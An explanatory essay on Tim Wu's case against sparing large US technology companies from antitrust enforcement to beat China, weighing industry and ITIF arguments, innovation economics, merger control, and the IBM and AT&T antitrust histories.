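# Tim Wu's case against protecting large US technology companies in order to beat China

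## The claim that the United States needs its technology giants to beat China

Since about 2018, large US technology companies and their defenders have argued that breaking up the companies, or regulating them heavily, would hand the lead in technology to China. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this "the China argument". He argues instead that a country that shields its dominant companies from competition at home ends up with weaker companies.

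Wu has taught at Columbia since 2006 and wrote *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), which calls for a return to strict enforcement against monopolies. He advised President Biden on technology and competition policy from 2021 to 2023, and his Columbia Law School faculty profile, *Timothy Wu*, repeats a description of him as the "architect" of the administration's policies in those areas. He has therefore taken part in the dispute he studies.

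### Antitrust, breakups and national champions

US antitrust law prohibits monopolization, collusion and mergers that reduce competition. Other countries usually call this competition law. The oldest statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits monopolizing a market or making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Congress added two more statutes in 1914 and tightened the rules on mergers in 1950. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce these laws at the federal level.

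It is legal for a company to be large. The FTC explains in its guidance that a company may also hold a monopoly, and even charge high prices, so long as it did not gain or keep that position by unreasonable methods. Courts look in particular at whether the company had a legitimate business reason for what it did. A company is safe if it wins nearly all the customers in a market with a better product, but it may be breaking the law if it keeps them by shutting rivals out.

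When a company loses such a case, the judge can order it to change its conduct, license its technology, or split up. A breakup divides one company into several independent ones, by court order or negotiation. The best-known American examples are Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's oil company, and the Bell System, AT&T's telephone monopoly, which was split up in the 1980s. Breakups are rare, even when the government wins. Two federal judges have found that Google holds illegal monopolies, in online search and in advertising technology, but neither broke up the company, as Hendrix reported in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (2026).

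Wu thinks the United States has used these powers too little. In *Tim Wu Explains How Big Tech is Crippling Democracy* (2019), he told Lee that the country was facing the consequences of forty years of lax enforcement, and that Facebook had probably broken the law when it bought its rivals Instagram and WhatsApp. He belongs to the neo-Brandeisian school, which is named after the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis and holds that antitrust law should limit private power as well as high prices.

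A national champion is a company that its government protects or favours so that it can beat foreign rivals. The OECD's *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009), a record of discussions among competition authorities, lists common methods such as granting state aid, encouraging domestic companies to merge, and opposing foreign takeovers. Its longer list of industrial-policy tools includes exemptions from antitrust law. The OECD's secretariat concluded that the main assumptions behind creating national champions were weak, or that the evidence for them was "mixed at best".

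When the US technology companies began to talk about China, they mostly asked the government not to break them up, rather than to subsidize them or arrange mergers. Leaving them intact costs the Treasury nothing, which may be part of its appeal, but it is still a form of protection if the law would otherwise have required a breakup.

### How China entered the debate

On April 10, 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), testified before the Senate. Cambridge Analytica, a political research firm, had harvested the data of 87 million Facebook users, and Senator Orrin Hatch asked what changes in the law might prevent a repeat. Zuckerberg answered in part that users should give special consent for face recognition, but that American companies must still be able to innovate in such areas "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking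 points* called this a slightly odd point to make at a hearing about privacy.

Zuckerberg's notes were blunter. He left them on the table during a break, and an Associated Press photographer took a picture of them. Under the heading "Break Up FB?" he had the reply "U.S. tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies", according to Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018). So from the start, he was using the argument aloud against strict privacy rules and had it ready in his notes against a breakup.

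He made the breakup version public that July, in an interview with the technology site Recode. In a passage that Firstpost quotes, he said that if the United States decided to "clip the wings" of its companies, others were ready to take their place, "and they do not share the values that we have". He added that Chinese companies would be less likely to cooperate with the US government over election interference or terrorism. Axios' *Tech giants' new defense* (2018) paired this with a similar remark by Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Warner thought breakups were "worthy of some debate" but worried about what would happen "if we kneecapped American companies and they were simply replaced by Chinese tech companies".

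Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, made a similar argument in May 2019, after Chris Hughes, one of the company's co-founders, had called for a breakup. In the transcript from CNBC (2019), she says she had heard in private meetings with both parties in Washington that people were also worried about the size and power of Chinese technology companies, and realized that "those companies are not going to be broken up". She left the conclusion unstated, which made her version more careful than the one that later circulated. Open Markets Institute's *Why Monopolies Abroad Don’t Justify Monopolies at Home* (2019), a reply from an anti-monopoly group, summarized her as saying that Chinese companies would "fill the void".

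A few days later Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told *The Daily Telegraph* that "regulatory bias" in the United States and Europe was hurting Western technology companies to China's advantage. IBC reported that his example was payments and financial services, where he said Chinese companies had exploited strict Western rules to get ahead. He opposed breakups for different reasons. He saw no legal basis for them and expected them to raise prices. In a later conversation with the think tank CEPA, he also criticized the European Union's proposed AI law. He said it would keep AI systems out of critical infrastructure unless they could explain themselves, which none could do at the time.

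By 2020 the theme had become routine. The heads of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google raised Chinese technological dominance more than 30 times in one afternoon before the House antitrust subcommittee that July, according to a *New York Times* count cited in World Politics Review's *To Counter China Online, Regulate Big Tech*.

Critics have mostly answered by questioning the companies' motives. A Brookings paper (2020) called the "race with China" theme a smokescreen. Carnegie Endowment's *Fear of Chinese Competition Won’t Preserve U.S. Tech Leadership* (2022) noted that Zuckerberg had spent years courting Beijing before he turned against Chinese technology, and that Meta had paid a consulting firm to run a smear campaign against its Chinese-owned rival TikTok. This history helps explain why the companies adopted the argument when they did, but it does not show that the argument is wrong,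 and Warner, who was open to debating breakups, shared the worry.

### The AI version

At the Aspen Ideas Festival in the summer of 2019, Nicholas Thompson, then editor-in-chief of *WIRED*, presented Wu with a version of the argument that directly concerned AI. Thompson said he would make Facebook's case as fairly as he could. He said that Zuckerberg, who had spoken at the festival the day before, had not made this particular point, but that others at Facebook had.

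In his statement, some technologies require large companies. Many kinds of AI need "massive data sets and massive compute" (computing power), which only the large technology companies have. Meanwhile, "it's not like China is going after Alibaba", the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. The US government would be hurting its own companies while the Chinese government helped theirs. Wu answered that Facebook was in effect asking to become a regulated monopoly, a single dominant company that the state accepts and supervises.

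Thompson's argument concerns inputs, whereas Zuckerberg's concerned customers. Zuckerberg predicted that if Facebook shrank, people in other countries would use a Chinese service. Jim Lewis, a former State Department official, cast doubt on that prediction in 2018, when he spoke to Axios. Chinese companies faced "significant obstacles" abroad whatever happened to Facebook, including that few people trusted them to keep data from their government. On Thompson's argument, if an AI system needs more data and computing power than a mid-sized company can assemble, the pieces of a divided company may be unable to build it, however loyal their users are. His remark about Alibaba is a separate point about unequal treatment, and it soon became outdated, since Beijing began a sweeping crackdown on its own technology companies about a year later.

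### The case for large companies

The fullest defence of large technology companies' size is *America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. It is a reply to Lina Khan, the neo-Brandeisian who then chaired the FTC, but most of it applies equally to Wu.

The ITIF article mostly takes economies of scale for granted. Developing a piece of software costs roughly the same whether ten million people use it or a billion. If a company spends $10 billion on a new system, the cost per user is $10 with a billion users and $100 with a hundred million. The larger company can therefore afford projects that would ruin the smaller one. Facebook has applied the same reasoning to safety. In Thompson's summary, it argues that smaller platforms could not hire 30,000 people to look for harmful content.

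ITIF also argues that corporate revenue must fund the research the United States needs, because federal debt has put an end to large new programmes. It calls the semiconductor subsidies of the CHIPS and Science Act "a one-time affair". China, it says, has no such limit, or at least behaves as if it had none, so US companies spending their own money will be competing with Chinese companies backed by their government. The US revenue available for research is concentrated in a few companies. In 2021, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Huawei were the world's six largest research spenders. The five US companies together spent more than the top 81 Chinese-owned companies combined, and Amazon alone spent more than the whole of Canada, France or Italy. ITIF grants that smaller companies matter to innovation, but says many are "sitting ducks" for Chinese rivals because they lack scale and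 ample funds.

These numbers show that research spending is concentrated where ITIF says it is, but they are weaker evidence about what a breakup would do. If a court separated Instagram from Meta, Instagram would keep its advertising revenue and could spend it on research too. Total research would fall only if something else happened as well. The successors might duplicate each other's work or be too small for the most expensive projects, or competition between them might lower prices and reduce the profits that paid for the research. The last possibility is probably the best reading of ITIF's case, because research would then fall as a result of antitrust succeeding in increasing competition.

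The case also depends on timing, because a company under attack from its own government may lose ground that it cannot win back. ITIF believes this has already happened several times. When the Justice Department made RCA, the leading consumer electronics company of the 1950s, give away its patents, Japanese manufacturers benefited. AT&T, under similar pressure, licensed the transistor cheaply to foreign companies, including Siemens and Ericsson. The threat of a breakup made IBM's managers "timid", and they stopped watching their competitors. Only some of the kinds of damage ITIF describes involve dividing a company. A licensing order can pass technology to foreigners without breaking up the company, and a lawsuit can distract managers even if the government never wins it. Wu interprets much of the same history in the opposite way.

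### Three claims that need separate support

The case for protecting the companies combines three claims: size helps innovation, rivalry with China makes innovation more important, and antitrust enforcers should therefore hold back. A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others, but defenders of the companies often offer evidence for one as though it settled the rest.

Whether size helps innovation is an economic question that does not depend on China. The claim assumes that the benefits of scale continue up to the size these companies have already reached, which goes much further than saying that scale matters. During Europe's own debate about champions, BWB, the Austrian competition authority, said that larger companies can sometimes produce more cheaply but that the advantage is frequently very limited. The claim also assumes that large companies spend their profits on research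 that would not otherwise happen, and that smaller ones could not get the same resources by raising money from investors or renting computing power. Size is also easily confused with dominance, but two large companies that compete hard with each other may both have all the scale they need.

The claim about stakes is political. It assumes that US and Chinese companies are competing for the same thing, which was only partly true of social media in 2018, when China had its own services and its internet companies had had little success abroad. It also assumes that a Chinese lead would harm people other than the shareholders of US companies, which Zuckerberg tried to show with his remarks about values and terrorism. Even if both assumptions hold, whether rivalry with China is a reason to leave the giants alone or to enforce the law harder depends on whether protection or competition leads to more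 innovation. Khan concluded that the rivalry called for stronger enforcement in the speech that provoked ITIF, saying that "we need to protect innovation from our monopolies".

Both of those claims must be true to justify holding back antitrust enforcement. The harm from enforcement must also arrive soon enough to affect the contest with China, and must outweigh whatever new companies would contribute. China's reluctance to break up its own giants, which Sandberg stressed, doesn't by itself justify protecting American ones, because China would be making a mistake if size is a handicap.

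The case for protecting these companies also depends on whether a particular antitrust remedy would damage the capability needed to compete with China, and remedies differ in their effects. Open Markets Institute argued that making Facebook sell WhatsApp and Instagram would not destroy any of the three businesses, and would mainly reduce the user data that Facebook could combine. Someone who believes that AI needs large pools of data might count that as a real loss, but would have much less reason to object to an order that stopped a company from excluding rivals without affecting its data centres.

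Finally, the claim holds only if there is no better way to pay for the research. In 2018 the *New York Times* columnist Farhad Manjoo argued that the federal government should respond to China by funding more research itself, as Axios noted at the time. ITIF answers that the deficit makes this unlikely. Its case for sparing the companies therefore depends on a forecast of what Congress will be willing to spend, as well as on the economics of scale.

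## Wu's reply: protected monopolies stop innovating

Wu answered the companies in a *New York Times* article on December 10, 2018, "Don't Fall for Facebook's 'China Argument'". He agrees that China's technology industry is a serious rival to the American one and that the Chinese government tends to favour its own companies, but he disagrees with the American companies about how the United States should respond.

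Wu thinks Facebook wants to be America's national champion in social media. He thinks national champions have a poor record, especially in technology, and that companies become strong enough to win abroad by having to compete at home.

His main evidence is the rivalry with Japan in the 1970s and 1980s, when Japan backed its large electronics companies while the US Justice Department sued IBM and AT&T. Wu says the lawsuits made room for new American companies, and the United States came out ahead. If the China argument were right, Japan should have taken the lead. Wu told a House subcommittee in *Where New Industries Get Their Start* (2019) that critics of the cases against AT&T, IBM and Microsoft had made much the same prediction, warning that interfering with national champions "would simply hand the future to Japan".

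Contrary to the companies' warning, Wu therefore argues that protecting Facebook would give China the lead, because a sheltered company has less reason to improve and the startups that might have created the next industry would struggle to get started.

The article is short and relies heavily on one comparison. Japan may have fallen behind for other reasons, and China is a much larger rival. Wu's case is stronger if there is a general reason to expect protected monopolies to stop innovating, and he had already given one in his book.

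### The theory in *The Curse of Bigness*

Wu's *The Curse of Bigness* (2018) came out shortly before the article. Much of it is about democracy and the political power of large companies, but it also contains the economic theory that his reply to Facebook depends on.

Wu criticizes the Chicago School, scholars associated with the University of Chicago who argued from the 1950s onwards that antitrust should be concerned only with consumer welfare, which in practice usually meant prices. Courts largely came to agree. Wu objects that this approach ignores the "dynamic" costs of monopoly, such as stagnation and stalled innovation, which are hard to measure and do not appear in this year's prices. His example is AT&T's 2018 merger with the media company Time Warner, where the legal fight centered on whether cable customers might pay an extra 45 cents a month.

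Wu accepts that economies of scale exist, but says they run out. As a company grows, its costs per unit fall for a while, level off, and eventually rise again as it adds managers and layers of control. It may also adapt more slowly. Managers often keep expanding anyway, since running a larger company gives them more power, and an inefficient company can survive for decades if it keeps rivals out, for example through exclusive deals with distributors. Wu's example is General Motors, which people considered a model of efficiency in the 1950s but which eventually went bankrupt. His account is plausible for car manufacturing but applies less clearly to software, where, as ITIF pointed out, the cost per user can keep falling as the number of users rises.

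Wu also argues that breakups can revive an industry. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld the division of Standard Oil into 34 companies. Their combined value doubled within a year and rose fivefold within several years. He says the breakup of the early film trust led to the rise of the American film industry, and that the cases against AT&T and IBM set off booms in telecommunications and computing. The Standard Oil figures show that a breakup need not destroy a company's value, but they are weak evidence that the breakup caused the growth, because American demand for cars and petrol was also rising rapidly.

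The book also explains why Wu used the term "regulated monopoly" when Thompson put Facebook's case to him at Aspen. In the 1912 presidential election, Theodore Roosevelt, who had sued Standard Oil when he was president, proposed that the federal government stop breaking up the trusts and supervise them instead. Woodrow Wilson, advised by Louis Brandeis, and William Howard Taft both promised to restore competition. Wilson won, and Congress strengthened the antitrust laws in 1914. Wu concludes that the country chose competition over supervised monopoly and has never democratically reversed that choice. He counts the votes for Wilson and Taft, about 65 percent of the total, as votes for competition. People had many other reasons to vote for either man, so the laws of 1914 are firmer evidence. For Wu, a government that shields Facebook in return for its help against China would revive the arrangement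 Roosevelt proposed.

### What a monopoly gains from a new product

Economists have long disagreed about whether a monopoly has more or less reason to innovate than other companies. An example with invented numbers shows why. An incumbent earns 10 from its existing product, and either the incumbent or an entrant could develop a better one.

| Who has the new product | Incumbent earns | Entrant earns |
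|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 |
| The incumbent | 12 | 0 |
| The entrant | 2 | 7 |

A monopolist protected from entry has less reason to innovate than a new firm would, because its new product mostly replaces profits it already has. Economists now call this the replacement effect. Suppose the monopolist earns 10 without the new product and 12 with it. It gains only 2 by innovating, so if development costs 5, it won't develop the product. A new firm has no existing sales to lose, so it would earn 12 from the same product, or 7 after development costs, and would go ahead. Kenneth Arrow, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made this argument in 1962.

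Wu described the same behaviour to the subcommittee. He said giant companies do innovate, but "incrementally, carefully, and in a way designed to protect their existing revenue streams".

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that the result changes when others can enter. If the incumbent does nothing, the entrant will launch the product and the incumbent's profit will fall to 2. By getting the product first, the incumbent earns 12, a gain of 10. The entrant stands to gain only 7, so the incumbent will be willing to spend more on research or pay more for a patent. The incumbent has more to gain because a single company selling both products earns 12, while two competing companies earn only 9 between them. Some of the difference goes to customers through lower prices.

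This partly supports the defenders of large companies, because the incumbent now has the strongest reason to innovate of anyone in the market. But it has that reason only because a rival could replace it. If the government removes that threat, the incumbent's gain from innovating falls from 10 back to 2, even though the company is as large and rich as before. Size may give a company the means to do research, but in this example the motive comes from the possibility that a rival will enter the market.

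The example is also relevant to ITIF's point about very expensive projects. If the new product costs 8 to develop, no entrant will attempt it, so the incumbent faces no threat and will not attempt it either. Neither protection nor open entry leads anyone to develop it. This may be one reason Wu asks in his testimony for public research funding alongside antitrust, and cites the internet, which began as a federal project with no business model.

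The strength of Arrow's replacement effect depends on how far the new product replaces the old one. A company entering a market where it earns nothing has no profits there to protect, so the effect doesn't discourage it from innovating. The effect therefore can't show that large companies are poor innovators in general. It applies to products that threaten their existing business, which are the ones Wu cares about most.

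Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian-born economist, made the classic case for large companies in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He argued that large companies can afford research and survive failures, and that the hope of monopoly profits gives them a reason to take risks. He didn't worry much about monopoly because he expected a new product or method to eventually replace the old company, a process he called "creative destruction". In a footnote in *The Curse of Bigness*, Wu replies that Schumpeter didn't take seriously how much monopolies invest in keeping others out, or how far governments can shield them. This is an especially good answer to the China argument, because Schumpeter's defence of monopoly relies on competitors eventually being able to replace it, and a government that protects a national champion is trying to prevent that.

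The evidence that competition increases innovation is more mixed than Wu suggests. A 2005 study of British companies by Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, as profits became too small to reward it. That supports Wu where a market has one dominant company and few challengers, but it doesn't show that more competition is always better.

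### Why merger control matters so much

An incumbent can also get the new product by buying the company that is developing it. Suppose an entrant has a working prototype and needs to spend another 3 to finish it. On its own it would then earn 7, for a gain of 4. If the incumbent buys the company and finishes the prototype, it earns 12 minus 3, which is 9, but if it shelves the prototype it earns 10. Competing with the entrant would leave the incumbent with a profit of only 2, so it would pay up to 8 for the company. The entrant will accept anything above 4. They might agree on a price of 6, and the incumbent would then shelve the product.

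Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma called such deals "killer acquisitions" in a 2021 study of the drug industry, and estimated that they made up 5 to 7 percent of the acquisitions in their sample. Even when the buyer does launch the product, customers have one fewer company to choose from.

Instagram is Wu's main example. Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012, when Instagram had gained 30 million users in eighteen months and was strong on phones, where Facebook was weak. British regulators approved the deal because they did not regard the two as close competitors, since Facebook had no important photo app and Instagram had no advertising revenue. *The Curse of Bigness* calls this conclusion absurd because teenagers were already switching from one to the other. Facebook bought WhatsApp two years later for $19 billion. By Wu's count, Facebook made 67 acquisitions without a challenge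 from the authorities, while Amazon made 91 and Google 214, though many were small purchases made to hire staff.

Facebook invested in Instagram rather than shelving it, and the service grew enormously. Wu's complaint has to be that the public lost what an independent Instagram might have done, such as competing on privacy, and nobody can observe that loss directly. In his testimony, he places the purchase in a longer pattern of established industries trying to absorb new ones before they become a threat. He calls this the "Kronos effect", after the Titan in Greek myth who swallowed his children.

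Wu's remedy is stricter control of mergers. He suggests a higher standard for deals worth more than $6 billion, and perhaps a flat ban on mergers that leave a market with fewer than four major companies. He also wants enforcers to re-examine old mergers, because the effects of a deal are hard to predict. Without such controls, open entry would not achieve much, because the incumbent would buy the startups that threatened it.

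A serious objection is that the prospect of a buyout persuades people to start companies. In the example above, suppose the entrant had to spend 5 to build its prototype. If it can sell for 6, it makes a profit of 1. If the law forbids the sale, it earns only 4 by competing, so it loses 1 and would have been better off not starting. Stricter merger control could therefore leave the incumbent with fewer challengers.

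Wu knows the argument that investors can back startups "confident that everyone will earn their payout". He answers that the United States is becoming a country where entrepreneurs dream of being bought instead of building something of their own, and he points to a long decline in the rate at which Americans start companies. But that decline extends across the whole economy, including many industries without a technology giant, so it is not good evidence that acquisitions by Facebook and Google are to blame. Merger control can help Wu's case if it stops the giants from buying dangerous rivals but leaves startups other ways to sell, such as to a smaller competitor or on the stock market.

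### Competition from China itself

A defender of the companies could accept all this and reply that Chinese firms already pose a threat of entry. TikTok has forced Meta to change its products. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the FTC's case over Instagram and WhatsApp, finding that Meta did not currently hold a monopoly, in large part because TikTok and YouTube competed with it.

In *Antitrust and Industrial Policy*, a later draft paper, Wu accepts that imports can discipline a domestic industry but says they are a poor substitute for competition at home. When a foreign company provides the competition, it also takes much of the profit. In the numerical example, American companies earn a total profit of 9 if the entrant is American and 2 if it is Chinese. The example also illustrates that an American incumbent can often buy its American challengers but can't count on buying a Chinese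 one. If the law lets it buy all its domestic challengers, its first serious rival may well be foreign.

Wu counts antitrust among the ways a government can strengthen an industry. He calls subsidies and tariffs "aid", public research and roads "support", and antitrust "discipline", which he compares to an athlete training against good opponents. He quotes George Romney, the head of a small car company, who said in 1958 that companies without enough competition would become "soft and flabby", like boxing champions with nobody to fight.

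*Antitrust's "Curse of Bigness" Problem*, D. Daniel Sokol's review of Wu's book, describes Wu as the intellectual leader of the neo-Brandeisian movement. Sokol, a law professor, argued in 2015 that antitrust and industrial policy are in tension, because industrial policy invites politicians to favour particular companies. Wu replies that antitrust is less open to such favouritism than subsidies are. Companies lobby for subsidies, but no company wants the government to sue it, and a government that sues must prove its case in court. He admits that companies lobby for lawsuits against their rivals.

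Wu also concedes two ways antitrust could weaken a country's industry. Blocking a merger might stop companies, such as two hypothetical small steel producers, from reaching the size they need to compete in world markets. And if a court makes a company license its technology freely, foreign rivals may benefit as well as domestic ones. These are two of the main dangers ITIF described, so Wu's disagreement with ITIF is partly about how often these dangers occur, which can't be determined from theory.

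### The security argument

Wu separately argues that a few very large platforms weaken national security because they make easy targets. A foreign government that wants to influence American voters, or steal their data, can reach most of them by learning how to exploit one or two companies. It would have to work harder if people were spread across many services with different designs. Facebook would reply that smaller services could not afford its large safety teams. These points may both be true, in which case a breakup would reduce the damage from a successful attack but perhaps make each company easier to exploit.

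Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, developed a fuller version of this argument in *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech* (2020). He questions the assumption that the big technology companies are on America's side in a contest with China. Many of them depend on China for factories, customers or research, which gives Beijing influence over them. A few months earlier, for example, Apple had removed a map app that Hong Kong protesters were using to track the police, a day after Chinese state media criticized it. Sitaraman also worries that the US government will come to depend on a handful of suppliers for important technology, and he thinks competition and public research are a safer basis for innovation.

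This weakens the idea of the companies as national champions, since a company that needs China's permission to make and sell its products is poorly placed to compete with China on behalf of the United States. It is less clear that a breakup would help, because a smaller Apple would still need factories and might find it harder to resist pressure from Beijing. Rules about supply chains or research abroad would address that danger more directly.

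### From argument to policy, and back

Wu's reply became official policy on July 9, 2021, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14036, "Promoting Competition in the American Economy". The order said the answer to the rising power of foreign monopolies was competition and innovation by companies of all sizes, "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization". It also named as a problem that dominant internet platforms were buying "nascent competitors", and encouraged the antitrust agencies to revise their merger guidelines, which they did in 2023.

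Wu was then a special assistant to the President, according to ProMarket's *A Conversation with Tim Wu* (2023). The order does not name its drafters, but Wu likely had a large part in it, given his position, the "architect" label that Columbia repeats, and how closely the order's wording matches his 2018 article.

President Trump revoked the order on August 13, 2025, in a short order that gave no reasons and proposed no other way to deal with foreign monopolies. The revocation ended a policy statement and its accompanying instructions but did not change the antitrust statutes. The government's existing lawsuits against large technology companies continued.

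## Whether the history of IBM, AT&T and Japan supports Wu

Wu's reply to Facebook rests mainly on his comparison with Japan. In BRINK News' *Is Antitrust Enforcement the West's Best Weapon Against Chinese Tech?*, he said that by Zuckerberg's logic the US government should have protected IBM, AT&T and Xerox. Instead, it put IBM through 13 years of antitrust scrutiny and broke AT&T into eight pieces.

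That is roughly what happened, but it doesn't show that the lawsuits caused the American success. Harm to IBM or AT&T doesn't refute Wu either, because his claim is about the country, not the two companies. Whether the history supports him depends largely on whether the business they lost went to other American companies or to foreign ones.

### IBM

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued to break up IBM, accusing it of illegally keeping a monopoly in general-purpose computers. The government estimated that IBM took about 70 percent of revenue in that market. The trial began in 1975 and lasted six years, and IBM called 856 witnesses. The Reagan administration dropped the case in January 1982, without a verdict or a settlement.

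In *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow*, Wu argues that the case succeeded anyway, because IBM behaved differently while under threat. His best evidence concerns software. In the 1960s IBM included programs in the price of its computers, so independent software companies had to compete with programs that customers thought of as free. In late 1968, with a lawsuit looming, IBM's general counsel warned that the company would lose if it had to defend this practice. The chief executive, Thomas Watson Jr., decided to price software separately, and in June 1969 IBM offered 17 programs on their own. Watson described the decision in his autobiography, which gives Wu direct evidence of the motive.

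The economist Richard Langlois offers the best rival account in *Memes and Myths of Antitrust*. He argues that IBM would have started selling software separately from its machines even without antitrust pressure. Programming was taking up a growing share of its costs, and other companies were selling equipment that plugged into IBM machines and ran on IBM's software without paying for it. An engineer involved in the decision recalled that managers had competitive reasons for it as well as legal ones. But Langlois accepts that the threat of a lawsuit may have hurried IBM along, and Wu accepts that the change might have come eventually. They mainly disagree about how much time antitrust saved, which is very hard to estimate. Wu adds that the pending suit kept IBM from tying the products together again. That could matter a lot, because the industry took a long time to grow. As late as 1987,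 American sales of packaged software were only $5.9 billion.

Wu's argument about the personal computer is weaker. IBM launched its PC in 1981 with an Intel processor and a Microsoft operating system, and it let Microsoft sell the same system to other manufacturers. Companies such as Compaq soon sold compatible machines. Wu concedes that IBM used outside parts mainly to save time, but points out that an exclusive contract with Microsoft would have been just as quick. He cites business scholars who partly attribute the decision to "antitrust phobia".

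Langlois thinks IBM simply failed to see how important the PC would become, and later drove customers away with a proprietary design. He also says the PC appeared just as IBM was defeating the government. The timing is better for Wu than Langlois suggests, because IBM was dealing with Microsoft in 1980, during the trial. Other facts fit Wu's explanation less well. By Wu's own account, IBM offered to buy a competing operating system outright, which is odd for a company afraid to own one. IBM also expected its copyright in the BIOS, a small piece of built-in code, to stop imitators, until rivals legally recreated the code. IBM may therefore have given up exclusive rights to Microsoft's software because it thought it had another way to control the market.

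Wu also notes that IBM turned down a chance to buy 10 percent of Microsoft in 1986, which he attributes to a lingering fear of antitrust authorities. But IBM had bought 12 percent of Intel in late 1982, only months after the case ended.

The IBM case provides good evidence that the threat of a breakup changes how a company behaves, though it cannot show that IBM broke the law or that a breakup would have worked, because the government abandoned it. Much of that evidence also describes damage, which weakens Wu's argument. IBM's lawyers stopped executives from analysing competitors and developers from buying rival machines, which is close to what ITIF means when it says the suit made IBM "timid". In Truth on the Market's *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (2020), a critical account, the law professor Richard Epstein says IBM improved its legal position by raising prices, and that its market share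 fell from about 50 percent in 1969 to 37 percent in 1982. If he is right, rivals gained some of their market share because IBM charged its customers more.

Wu and his critics largely agree that the case weakened IBM. The companies that benefited most in software and personal computers were American, including Microsoft, Intel, Compaq and Dell. Wu warns that before enforcers damage a leading company, they should be confident that competitors are ready to take advantage.

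### AT&T

AT&T's Bell System had more than 85 percent of the American market for both local and long-distance telephone service. Its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, had 82 percent of the equipment market. In 1974 the Justice Department sued, claiming that AT&T had used its control of local lines to keep out rival long-distance carriers and equipment makers.

The Defense Department had helped to save the Bell System in the 1950s by telling the Justice Department that a breakup would make Western Electric less useful to the military. It objected again in the early 1980s, when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger opposed the breakup on national security grounds. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige also warned that the suit endangered American leadership in telecommunications. Facebook later made much the same argument about China, but in AT&T's case it came from inside the government. William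 Baxter, who ran the antitrust division, continued the case, and AT&T agreed to settle on January 8, 1982, the same day the government dropped its case against IBM. From January 1984, seven regional companies ran local service, while AT&T kept long distance, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, its research arm.

Wu thinks the breakup's most important effect was to make room for online services such as CompuServe, Prodigy and AOL, and through them the commercial internet. But CompuServe was already selling to consumers in 1979, before the breakup, and the Federal Communications Commission had limited AT&T's involvement in data processing since the 1970s under separate rules. The online services are good evidence that restraining AT&T helped new industries, but it is hard to say how much the breakup itself contributed.

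The evidence on invention is better. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, counted patents by inventors living in the United States. They treated a technical field as related to telecommunications if Bell had received at least five patents in it in the ten years before the lawsuit. They compared 232 of these fields with 6,144 similar ones in which Bell had done little or nothing. Patenting followed much the same trend in both groups until 1982, when it began to rise faster in Bell's fields.

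| Measure | Change around the breakup |
|---|---|
| US patents in telecommunications fields, 1982–1990 | up 19% (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%) |
| All patents by Bell and its successors | down 24% |
| Their most-cited patents | up 37% |
| Share of Bell companies' equipment bought from Western Electric | 92% in 1982, 58% in 1986 |
| US makers of telephone and telegraph equipment | 259 in 1982, 403 in 1987 |

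The 19 percent increase amounts to 1,065 extra patents a year, which came from companies outside the Bell System. Bell patented less overall but produced more of the most-cited patents. Watzinger and Schnitzer also found that patents in oil-related fields rose by about 15 percent after the breakup of Standard Oil, which supports Wu better than the share prices he cites.

The study has some limits. Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, although research spending in the industry rose too. Telephone networks were going digital in the same years, and comparing similar fields may not fully remove the effect of that change. Watzinger and Schnitzer used a weighted average of other companies to estimate what an undivided Bell would have done. IBM made up 49 percent of the average for total patents, and it had just escaped a lawsuit of its own. If that led IBM to patent more, the estimate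 exaggerates Bell's decline.

In an earlier settlement, in 1956, AT&T avoided a breakup by agreeing, among other things, to license its existing patents without charge. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other companies. Innovation rose and stayed higher, but only outside telecommunications. In a working-paper version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) put the increase at 17 percent and found that it came mainly from young and small companies. Telecommunications probably saw no such increase because Bell still controlled the network, and free patents were of little use to a telephone maker that couldn't connect its telephones to it.

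Langlois objects that the 1956 settlement merely formalized what AT&T was already doing. In 1952, for example, 35 companies paid to attend a Bell Labs symposium on the transistor. But the Justice Department had filed its suit in 1949, so AT&T may have been generous partly because it was being sued.

### The loss of American telecom equipment

The most serious objection to Wu's account of AT&T comes from Robert Atkinson of ITIF. In *Who Lost Lucent?*, published in American Affairs, he argues that decades of federal pressure on AT&T were probably the main reason the United States no longer has a major maker of telecom network equipment. Once AT&T's regional phone companies were independent, they could buy from anyone and turned to foreign suppliers such as Ericsson, Siemens, NEC and Canada's Nortel. American manufacturers couldn't make up the lost sales abroad because most foreign telephone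 companies bought from their own country's suppliers. Deutsche Telekom, for example, bought 99.5 percent of its equipment from German companies between 1994 and 1998. AT&T spun off its equipment business as Lucent in the mid-1990s, and Lucent merged into the French company Alcatel in 2006, while China's Huawei was expanding rapidly.

The early part of this story is convincing. Western Electric lost business quickly after the breakup, as the table shows, and much of it went abroad. Wu writes that telecommunications, unlike computing, faced no significant foreign competition from the 1970s onward. That may be true of telephone service, but it is wrong about equipment.

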